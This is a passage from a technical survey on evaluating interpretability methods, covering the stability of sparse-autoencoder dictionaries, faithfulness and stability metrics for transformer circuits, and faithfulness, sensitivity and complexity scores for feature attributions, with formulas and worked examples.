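| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.560 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE explains only 0.2 percentage points less variance than TopK, and its stability is close to that of convex NMF. However, its coherence of 0.973 means that the dictionary contains near-duplicates.

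Some of the gain in stability may also come from the set-up. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster centre rather than at random, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. Their dictionaries would be perfectly stable even if training changed nothing. The archetypal directions also have a large component in common, so even two unrelated archetypal dictionaries would look more alike than two unrelated TopK dictionaries.

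Two further tests suggest that the constraint has benefits beyond keeping the directions stable. The first checks whether a dictionary contains the directions that an image classifier uses to tell its classes apart. For each class, Fel and colleagues measured the similarity between the classifier's direction and the best-aligned latent, then averaged over classes. Across three models, with 32,000 latents, this average was between 0.17 and 0.31 for TopK and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE with the loosest limit. In small dictionaries, the SAE with this limit sometimes scored lower than TopK.

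The second test used collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and measured how well each object's presence could be predicted from a single latent. Accuracy was 94% to 96% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% to 83% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK latents provided little information. This is evidence that the relaxed archetypal SAE disentangles objects better, but the test used only artificial images and exactly as many latents as objects.

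### What instability means

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features a model really uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid decomposition among several. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement between runs is unlikely on real data, but reply that a decomposition is more useful when its parts recur, and that claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability.

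Latents that don't recur across runs aren't necessarily arbitrary. A model may represent far more concepts than a dictionary has room for, so each run could learn a different sample of them. Paulo and Belrose found some unmatched latents that were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. However, interpretability alone is weak evidence that a latent isn't arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also get high scores for their explanations, even though hardly any of their latents are stable.

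Under the sampling account, each run draws its unstable latents from a fixed set. In the main GPT-2 setting, about 1,600 latents per run were unstable, each recurring in at most 5% of other runs, so the set must contain at least 32,000 members. That is plausible for language, which has many rare patterns, and unstable latents do tend to be rare. Their explanations mention substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents also harms reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even at four times the number.

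Gerasimov and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which runs find the same region of the activation space but divide it differently. If a model uses a whole plane to represent something, one SAE may describe the plane with two perpendicular directions and another with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each latent then has a similarity of only about 0.71 to its closest counterpart, although both dictionaries cover the plane. In a region with more dimensions, the similarities can fall below the 0.7 threshold. To test this, they built artificial data from 80 unrestricted directions and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while the latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

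In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one run also accounted well for those of other runs. But these latents span the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the activation's 768 dimensions, so the shared region is far less specific than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

If each run learns only a sample of a larger set of features, combining runs should help. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 most reproducible ones as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Stability and fidelity therefore don't have to conflict, but this method requires training several SAEs to produce one. The further training also made some latents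 less reproducible, which suggests that directions specific to one run help reconstruction.

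## Size, faithfulness and stability of circuits

Two searches can find different circuits for the same task, just as two training runs can produce different feature dictionaries. Researchers need to know how well each circuit explains the task before they can judge whether the difference matters.

### Switching off the rest of the network

A circuit consists of nodes, which are usually attention heads and MLPs, and edges, which carry one node's output to a later node. GPT-2 small has 156 such nodes and, in a common way of counting, 32,491 edges. To score a circuit, a researcher runs the model on an input and replaces (ablates) the output of every part outside the circuit. As with loss recovered, the replacement can be zeros (zero ablation) or an average, here over similar inputs (mean ablation). It can also be the output from one similar input with a different answer, such as the same sentence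 with other names (counterfactual ablation). Zero ablation removes everything a part contributes, while mean and counterfactual ablation remove only what varies between the inputs and keep constant information, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

The researcher then compares the result with the full model's, usually by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word, and the difference is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. With m as the logit difference, faithfulness is:

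f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 on the "Mary and John" sentences, and Wang and colleagues' circuit differed from that by 0.46.

### Circuit completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can miss half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate chains of attention heads, A and B, and produces a logit difference of 4 as long as at least one chain works. A circuit containing only A also produces a difference of 4, so it is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher knocks out A in both the model and the circuit, the model still produces a difference of 4 because of B, while the circuit produces 0.

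Wang and colleagues turned this test into a definition of circuit completeness. With F as the average logit difference and M as the full model, a circuit C is complete if the following score is small for every set K of the circuit's nodes:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Minimality requires every node in a circuit to make a difference. Removing one head of A from a circuit with both chains changes nothing, because B can produce the same result, but the head is still useful. A node v therefore passes if |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large for some set of nodes K. When K is chain B, removing a head from A lowers the score from 4 to 0.

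GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simpler circuit leaves out these backup heads and some heads that work against the correct name. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit, but random knockouts showed that it was less complete.

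The 26-head circuit passed the random knockout tests, but a targeted search found a set of heads K with an incompleteness score of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so a good completeness result depends partly on how thoroughly the researchers searched.

### Faithfulness across sizes

Most search methods rank edges by importance and keep the top ones, so the circuit's size depends on a cut-off the researcher chooses. A score measured at one size therefore has the same weakness as a dictionary's reconstruction error measured at one L0.

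Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests each search method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. With C_k as the circuit containing a share k of the edges, the two scores are:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0.5. Finding the parts that help with the task improves CPR, while CMD measures how closely the circuit matches the model, including the parts that hurt. The benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges so that circuits made of nodes can be compared with circuits made of edges.

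The tasks are completing the "Mary and John" sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each used only on tasks it can do. A fifth model was trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method ranks the right edges highest.

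Measuring each edge's effect exactly takes a separate run per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in an edge's value between the original and the counterfactual input by the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in that value. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. The first column of results below gives the probability that an edge of the known circuit ranks above an edge outside it, and the others give CMD:

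| Method and ablation | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Exact effects, counterfactual | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
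| Node version of EAP-IG, counterfactual | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG did best on average. Node circuits did poorly because each node brings in many edges. Computing exact effects worked surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, perhaps because this slow method was run on fewer examples, or because the effect of removing one edge doesn't predict the effect of removing many together.

CMD depends little on how well a method finds small circuits, because circuits with at most 5% of the edges account for only a twentieth of the area. A method that recovered nothing up to 5% and everything from 10% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.07, close to EAP-IG's on the multiple-choice questions. In GPT-2 small, 10% is more than 3,000 edges, far too many to read, so anyone who wants a readable circuit needs to see the whole curve.

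A high CPR, however, isn't evidence that a circuit closely matches the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a competition on the benchmark, reports a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for EAP-IG with Gemma-2 on the name sentences. The two scores must come from different circuits, because a curve that averages 3.20 is on average at least 2.20 away from 1. The circuits behind the CPR presumably leave out edges that work against the correct answer, so they perform the task better than the model does.

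The competition's three teams improved mostly on CPR, where averaging several methods raised the GPT-2 score from 1.85 to 2.43. The gains on CMD were small. One entry discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the data. It matched or slightly beat EAP-IG on most tasks, but its CMD for Llama-3.1 on multiple choice was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

### How the ablation changes the score

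The benchmark makes everyone use the same ablation, because a circuit's score can vary widely with the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit. The original procedure, mean ablation of nodes at particular word positions, had given it a score of 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% at those positions. Using counterfactual values instead of means lowered the scores, as did ablating at every position, and some combinations scored below 0%.

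In a tiny model built to compute the share of x's in a text so far, one edge supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation, because the counterfactual replacement carries the same positions. Both results are valid, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so a faithfulness score has no fixed meaning unless the researcher names the ablation.

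Later results show the same dependence on the ablation method. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scored twelve circuits from several model families. All of them recovered at least 0.91 of their model's performance with patched-in activations, but the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 with zero ablation. There is a hint of this in the benchmark table too. EAP with mean ablation ranked the known circuit's edges slightly better than EAP with counterfactual ablation, but its CMD was far worse on GPT-2. The benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual ablation, which favours methods that also use it to find circuits.

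Miller and colleagues also found individual sentences with scores of tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace most such extremes to division by a number near zero. If the full model's logit difference changes by 0.01 on some sentence and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Changes of 4 and 3 would give a much better score of 0.75, even though the gap is five times as large. In their experiments, the worst scores came mainly from sentences on which the full model's logit difference barely changed. This is a good reason to average the logit differences before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did.

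### Stability under new data and new settings

Circuit studies usually report size and some form of faithfulness. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out that the usual scores leave out stability. They measured it with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67.

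They ran EAP-IG on three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average index was 0.56 when they resampled the same dataset 100 times with replacement, 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its index under resampling is at least 0.8, which means that circuits of equal size share at least about 89% of their edges.

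Part of the instability comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge varied between inputs by about half its average size. EAP's estimates were noisier, often varying by more than their average. Averaging over a dataset reduces this noise, but the cut-off amplifies what remains, because a tiny change in score can add an edge to the circuit or remove it.

Changing the settings altered the circuits more. For the task of naming a year later than a given one, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits shared three edges, which gives an index of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so faithfulness could not be used to choose between them. The index was even lower on the name sentences, at 0.071, but this is weaker evidence. The circuits for that task had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed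 with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so none of them explained its behaviour.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once for GPT-2 small and the name sentences, taking every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The index between pairs of circuits averaged 0.14, with a median of 0.04. Differences in size explain some of these low values, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can't have an index above 0.05 with one of 200. The choices of ablation and counterfactual inputs together accounted for 79% of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale).

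Mahale's more worrying result is that the circuits lay in different parts of the model, with about 48% mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed in which layers they mainly occupied, compared with 38% for random circuits. Circuit searches therefore find something real, but an auditor who relied on a single search could easily report the wrong part of the model. The study covers one small model and one task, and over half of its circuits came from one of the four evaluation metrics because the others more often produced no circuit.

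Better estimates help keep circuits stable under resampling. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which changes how EAP-IG combines its steps. Suppose an edge's value stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 4 in the second, while the gradient is 3 and then 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 8. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient and gets 4, because the larger gradient falls in the step where the edge didn't change. Across four models, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's under fresh samples, with similar faithfulness. More data also helps. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studies image models, overlap between runs rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 128 images.

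Another approach is to repeat the search and keep what recurs. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the search under many settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component of an image model only if it appears often enough across 1,000 random deletions from the data. When this procedure was repeated 40 times, the results had an average overlap of 0.97. This shows that 1,000 deletions are enough to give consistent results on the same data, but not that the results would be stable on new data.

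Some uses of circuits don't need stable edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B and averages the latents' directions into vectors for steering the model. Between two samples of the data, the index for edges was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. For steering, the average direction matters more than which edges produced it, but unstable edges are still a problem for someone who wants to know how the model works.

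### One mechanism or several

Circuit evaluations also usually don't measure disentanglement. Neither CPR nor CMD tests whether a circuit holds only one mechanism, and a search over mixed data can merge two mechanisms into one circuit, as Rai and colleagues showed with addition and the boxes.

Circuits can also vary within a single task. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with heavy overlap within each group and almost none between them. The other tasks they examined also had different circuits for different templates.

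This seems to contradict the 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts, but they averaged edge scores over whole datasets. An average over several templates can be stable even if it describes no single sentence well. Their paraphrasing test also left out the verb task.

Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Training models to have mostly zero weights didn't solve the problem in their tests, since circuits for different tasks also came to overlap more. An intervention may therefore fail on unfamiliar wording. For example, one circuit encouraged plural verbs in one sentence, but when they applied it to another, the model favoured the singular.

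## Faithfulness, stability and complexity of feature attributions

Researchers score a feature attribution's faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the model's output changes as the attribution predicts. The score depends on which changes they test, just as a circuit's score depends on how they switch off parts of the network. They can also score an attribution's stability and complexity without any retraining.

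### The formulas

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how far an attribution's predictions are from what the model does:

infidelity(x) = E[(I · φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here f is the model, x is the input and φ(x) is the attribution, with one number per feature. I is a change to the input, such as lowering one feature by 1, and E is the average over the changes the researcher chose. I · φ(x) multiplies each feature's change by its number in φ(x) and adds the results, giving the change in output that the attribution predicts. The actual change is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is zero if every prediction is right.

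The numbers in this formula are effects per unit of change. Many methods instead return a feature's whole contribution relative to a baseline, such as a black image. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing methods only with others of the same kind.

For stability, they look for the nearby input whose attribution differs most from the original:

max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

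The bars stand for distance, and r is a radius that the researcher sets. The local Lipschitz score, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divides by the distance between the inputs:

local Lipschitz score(x) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε

If an attribution jumps by 1 between two inputs that are 0.001 apart, the Lipschitz score is at least 1,000, while the jump adds only 1 to max-sensitivity. In ReLU networks, the Lipschitz score of a gradient can be infinite, which is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity.

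Researchers can only estimate either maximum by searching, and a short search makes a method look more stable than it is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used 200 evaluations per input, choosing each based on the earlier ones. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a new attribution method, used 10 random samples for both scores. Randomness in the method itself makes it look less stable than it is. LIME, a popular method, fits a linear model to the explained model's outputs for randomly altered copies of the input, and *ExplainBench* warns that its attributions can therefore vary from run to run. If this randomness changes the attributions by 0.01 between two inputs that are 0.001 apart, it alone produces a Lipschitz score of 10.

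The usual complexity score comes from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, by Bhatt, Weller and Moura. It is the entropy of the features' shares in the attribution:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Complexity is 0 if one feature has all of the attribution and ln d if all d features have equal shares. The maximum grows with the number of features, so the scores for a ten-line form and a 500-word document are not directly comparable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes the entropy of only the top few entries when it compares different kinds of explanation.

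Like other measures of size, entropy is only a rough guide to a reader's effort. An attribution that gives one feature a share of 0.5 and fifty others 0.01 each has an entropy of 2.65, about the same as one that splits equally among fourteen features. Most readers would find the first easier, because they can remember the main feature and ignore the rest.

### Three attributions for one model

Suppose the model is f = 3a + b, and a researcher tests infidelity by lowering either a or b by 1, with equal probability. She compares three attributions, each of which stays the same for every input:

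| Attribution for (a, b) | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity | Features used | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.56 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The attribution (2, 2) predicts a drop of 2 in both cases, while the real drops are 3 and 1, so each squared error is 1. The attribution (3, 0) is correct for a and off by 1 for b, so its average squared error is 0.5. Max-sensitivity is the same for all three attributions because none of them changes with the input. Entropy ranks (3, 0) as the simplest because it leaves out b, which the model uses.

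The infidelity ranking depends on the changes tested. If the researcher always lowers a and b together, the output drops by 4. Both (3, 1) and (2, 2) predict this correctly, because only an attribution's total matters when the change is always the same. But (3, 0) predicts 3 and has an infidelity of 1, so it is now worse than (2, 2). Yeh and colleagues prove that several existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes. The gradient does so for tiny changes to one feature at a time. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, does so for a particular way of removing random groups of features.

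A test can therefore favour a method designed around the same changes to the input. Yeh and colleagues compared attributions on images of handwritten digits. When they removed random squares of pixels, the attribution they had designed for such removals had an infidelity of 0.46, against 1.20 for SHAP. When they instead made the changes that SHAP is based on, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

Bhatt and colleagues instead measure faithfulness with a correlation. They set random groups of features, all of the same size, to a baseline and correlate the drop in output with the sum of each group's attributions. In the example, with both features at 1, a baseline of 0 and one feature removed at a time, (3, 1) and (3, 0) both score 1. So does (30, 10), whose infidelity would be 405. When the group size is fixed, multiplying every attribution by the same positive number or adding the same amount to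 each does not change the correlation. The attributions (2, 2) have no score because the correlation requires both quantities to vary, as Shanklin and colleagues specify.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained two image classifiers on pictures with captions, one relying only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people saw attributions and guessed which half of the image the model had used. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, close to chance, and 88% of the time with an attribution that minimised infidelity. The second attribution had an advantage because the researchers had defined infidelity by removing exactly the left or right half of the image. The experiment shows that infidelity can be useful when the changes used to measure it match the question people want answered.

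### When an explanation should change

A perfectly stable attribution is wrong about any model that uses different features for different inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME and SHAP on two classifiers of points in a plane. Both methods gave stable attributions for a linear classifier, which weights the features the same way everywhere, but for a neural network, the attributions of some neighbouring points differed considerably. A stability score alone can't separate the variation that came from the network from the variation that came from the methods.

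Researchers often assume that an explanation shouldn't change if the output doesn't. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did so in their test with noisy digits, where they found the explanations unstable, and they found the same instability in the gradient attribution for a photograph of a dog. Bhatt and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of sensitivity, which compares an input only with neighbours that have the same output.

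But a model can give the same output for different reasons. Suppose a bank's risk score is the larger of an applicant's two debts, f = max(a, b). At (1.1, 1.0) the score is 1.1 and depends only on a. At (1.0, 1.1) it is still 1.1 but depends only on b. The correct attributions for small changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart although the inputs are only 0.14 apart. The Lipschitz score is therefore at least 10, even if only inputs with equal outputs are compared. A method that gave both applicants similar attributions would mislead at least one of them about which debt to pay off.

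Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that there is no ideal Lipschitz score and use theirs only to compare methods. They argue that the right amount of stability depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. But someone studying the phenomenon behind the data may prefer an explanation that is more stable than the model, because it keeps only what the model uses consistently.

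An attribution's sensitivity is more fairly judged against the model's own sensitivity than against zero. Yeh and colleagues show that if an attribution changes much more between nearby inputs than the model's output does, its infidelity must be high somewhere in the neighbourhood. This standard needs some care in the debt example, where the outputs are equal but the slopes differ. A researcher can check such a case by lowering each debt slightly and seeing whether the score changes.

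### What smoothing gains and costs

SmoothGrad makes an attribution more stable by averaging it over many noisy copies of the input. Yeh and colleagues prove that the smoothed attribution's max-sensitivity is at most the original attribution's average max-sensitivity over nearby inputs. The benefit is greatest when the original is unstable at only a few points.

Smoothing can also make an attribution more faithful. Suppose the output depends on a feature x as f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x), a line of slope 1 with a small ripple. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, but it makes the gradient swing between 0 and 2. Averaging the gradient over several ripples gives about 1, which is more stable and better predicts how the output changes when x changes by one unit.

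The result is different when the model really does behave differently on either side of a boundary. For the bank's risk score, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each debt and averaging the gradients gives:

| | Gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution at (1.1, 1.0) | (1, 0) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| Attribution at (1.0, 1.1) | (0, 1) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| Distance between the two attributions | 1.41 | 0.16 |
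| Entropy | 0 | 0.69 |
| Infidelity when one debt falls by 0.1 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Infidelity when one debt falls by 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Smoothing makes the attribution far more stable but less sparse, because the second debt now gets nearly half the attribution. Its effect on faithfulness depends on the size of the change tested. Smoothing introduces an error for small changes, where the gradient was exactly right, but halves the infidelity for large ones, because lowering a by 1 soon makes b the larger debt, which the gradient doesn't account for.

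Yeh and colleagues give a condition under which smoothing must help:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity in the neighbourhood

C₁ is small if the model's response to the tested changes varies little across the neighbourhood relative to the errors of nearby attributions. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if those errors point in different directions and cancel. If C₁ is 0.01, the bound guarantees that smoothing gives lower infidelity than the neighbourhood's average when C₂ is below 0.8. If C₁ is 0.16, C₂ has to be below 0.2, and if C₁ is above 0.25, the bound guarantees nothing. The condition is easier to meet for ripples than for boundaries.

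In their experiments, smoothing the gradient on handwritten digits lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they smoothed gradients multiplied by the input, which lowered infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 but left sensitivity at 1.15. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, smoothing another gradient method lowered sensitivity from 1.09 to 0.41 and left infidelity at 0.15. None of their smoothed attributions did worse than the original on either score, though they tested large changes to the input, where smoothing is most likely to help.

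Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that this outcome isn't general. They prove that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model gets stable explanations without losing faithfulness. For a model that isn't robust, smoothing makes explanations strictly more stable but can make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting evidence from six explanation methods on four kinds of network. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* describes a similar trade-off between the accuracy and robustness of attributions for images.

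The theorem from Yeh and colleagues covers only models and neighbourhoods that meet its condition, so these results don't contradict it. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found that smoothed attributions were better than plain gradients in some settings and worse in others. They also found that smoothing protects mainly against noise added to the input, and an attacker who combines such noise with other alterations can still manipulate the attribution.

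Whether a method appears faithful can also depend on the faithfulness score used. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested a related method, MeTFA, and found that it slightly lowered some standard faithfulness scores but raised scores designed to withstand noise. The paper suggests that the original attributions had fitted artefacts of single inputs. But an artefact that affects the output is part of what the model computes, so someone debugging the model may want to see it. Adding noise generally increases stability, so a researcher can make a smoothed method look as stable as she likes. Its stability score therefore means little without the noise level and a faithfulness score measured at that level.

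Averaging different methods involves a similar trade-off. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a weighted average of two attributions is no more sensitive than the weighted average of their sensitivities. But the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an entropy of 0, while their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest possible entropy for two features. They therefore designed ways of combining attributions that move towards the average only while complexity doesn't rise.

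### Scoring all three together

Software toolkits made it easy to compute many scores at once. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenXAI (2022) offered 11 scores for faithfulness and stability, and that Quantus (2023) offered 27 in six groups, including faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The paper drew on 362 publications that introduced or used such scores, and sorted the scores into 41 groups, each containing scores that work in similar ways.

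In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 scores to 13 attribution methods. They used eight datasets and four models that read documents such as receipts and forms. For each score, they ranked the methods on every combination of model and dataset, then averaged the ranks, because raw values from different settings aren't comparable.

No method ranked first on every criterion. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how the output changes, was the most faithful overall and among the least complex. Attention rollout, which traces how strongly the network's attention heads link each part of the input to the output, was the most stable but one of the two most complex, and its faithfulness varied. LIME did well on complexity but wasn't among the four most faithful methods. Occlusion, integrated gradients and the raw attention weights did best when all criteria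 were combined, although many of the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

Occlusion may lead in faithfulness partly because of how faithfulness was tested. Like occlusion, most of the faithfulness scores replace parts of the input with a baseline, and Saifullah and colleagues used the same baselines for the scores as for the attribution methods. This keeps the comparison consistent but favours methods that work in the same way as the scores.

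### How far the scores agree

Saifullah and colleagues also measured how similarly the scores rank the methods. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Scores compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Five common faithfulness scores, including faithfulness correlation and sufficiency | strong |
| Sensitivity-n with other faithfulness scores | about 0.5 to 0.65 |
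| Infidelity with other faithfulness scores | none |
| Monotonicity with other faithfulness scores | none |
| Entropy and two other complexity scores with one another | about 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Effective complexity with entropy | very weak |

Monotonicity is 1 if the output moves in only one direction as features are removed in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. It failed because the slightest noise makes it 0, and it was 0 for most inputs. Infidelity was nearly identical for all methods except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues consider both scores unsuitable for this setting. However, they tested only one version of infidelity, in which the changes to the input lead to a noisy baseline, and other changes might separate the methods better.

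The disagreement about complexity has a different source. Entropy depends only on the attribution. Effective complexity, as Subhash and colleagues describe it, is the smallest number of top features that keeps the model's expected loss within a set tolerance, so it also depends on whether the attribution ranks the right features highest. An attribution concentrated on three irrelevant words has low entropy but high effective complexity.

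Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested scores by deliberately damaging explanations. Their own faithfulness score measures how well someone could rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone. They turn the attributions into a curve showing each feature's effect at each of its values, then add up the effects for new inputs and compare the total with the model's output. On 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, SHAP reproduced the outputs with an average R² of 0.80 and LIME with 0.54. When they shuffled the effects within each curve, so that high incomes might get the effect of low ones, the scores fell to −0.42 and −0.22, worse than always guessing the average.

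Infidelity failed to detect the shuffled explanations, and the entropy and sparseness scores were better for damaged explanations than for intact ones. The entropy and sparseness results are less surprising, because neither score uses the model. The test also favours Selbæk and Hammer's own score, since shuffling destroys the information that their score uses. But infidelity is supposed to depend on that information too, and this is the second recent study in which it performed poorly.

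Scores can agree strongly and still be wrong, because scores that all replace features with the same baseline can share its faults. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes a more direct check, diagnosticity, which is the probability that a score rates the more faithful of two explanations higher when researchers already know which one is more faithful. When scores agree only weakly, the method that ranks best can depend on which score a paper uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one faithfulness score was often ranked lowest by another. It advises researchers to use several different scores and report where they disagree.

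### Why disentanglement is missing

Studies of attributions rarely score disentanglement. Saifullah and colleagues group their 17 scores under faithfulness, complexity, robustness and agreement with formal axioms. Dembinsky and colleagues list the qualities used in 30 reviews of explanation methods, and none is called disentanglement. Attribution studies probably leave it out because an attribution's parts are the input features themselves, while a feature dictionary learns its parts and can learn ones that mix concepts.

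Researchers group input features to make an attribution readable, but grouping can hide which features mattered. Saifullah and colleagues combine pieces of words into words and pixels into square patches. A patch that covers both a company's logo and the date on a letter gets a single number, so a reader can't tell which of the two mattered. Adding up numbers can also hide opposing effects. In one document, integrated gradients gave some words a positive number for their text and a negative one for their position on the page. The two nearly cancelled, so the words looked irrelevant although the method had found two strong influences.

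## What large comparisons show about how the scores relate

Most studies of new SAE designs mainly compare how well the SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs that differ in a few controlled settings and gave each one eight scores, including several for disentanglement. The results show which scores rise together, which diverge, and how much these relationships depend on which SAEs are compared.

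### The design of SAEBench

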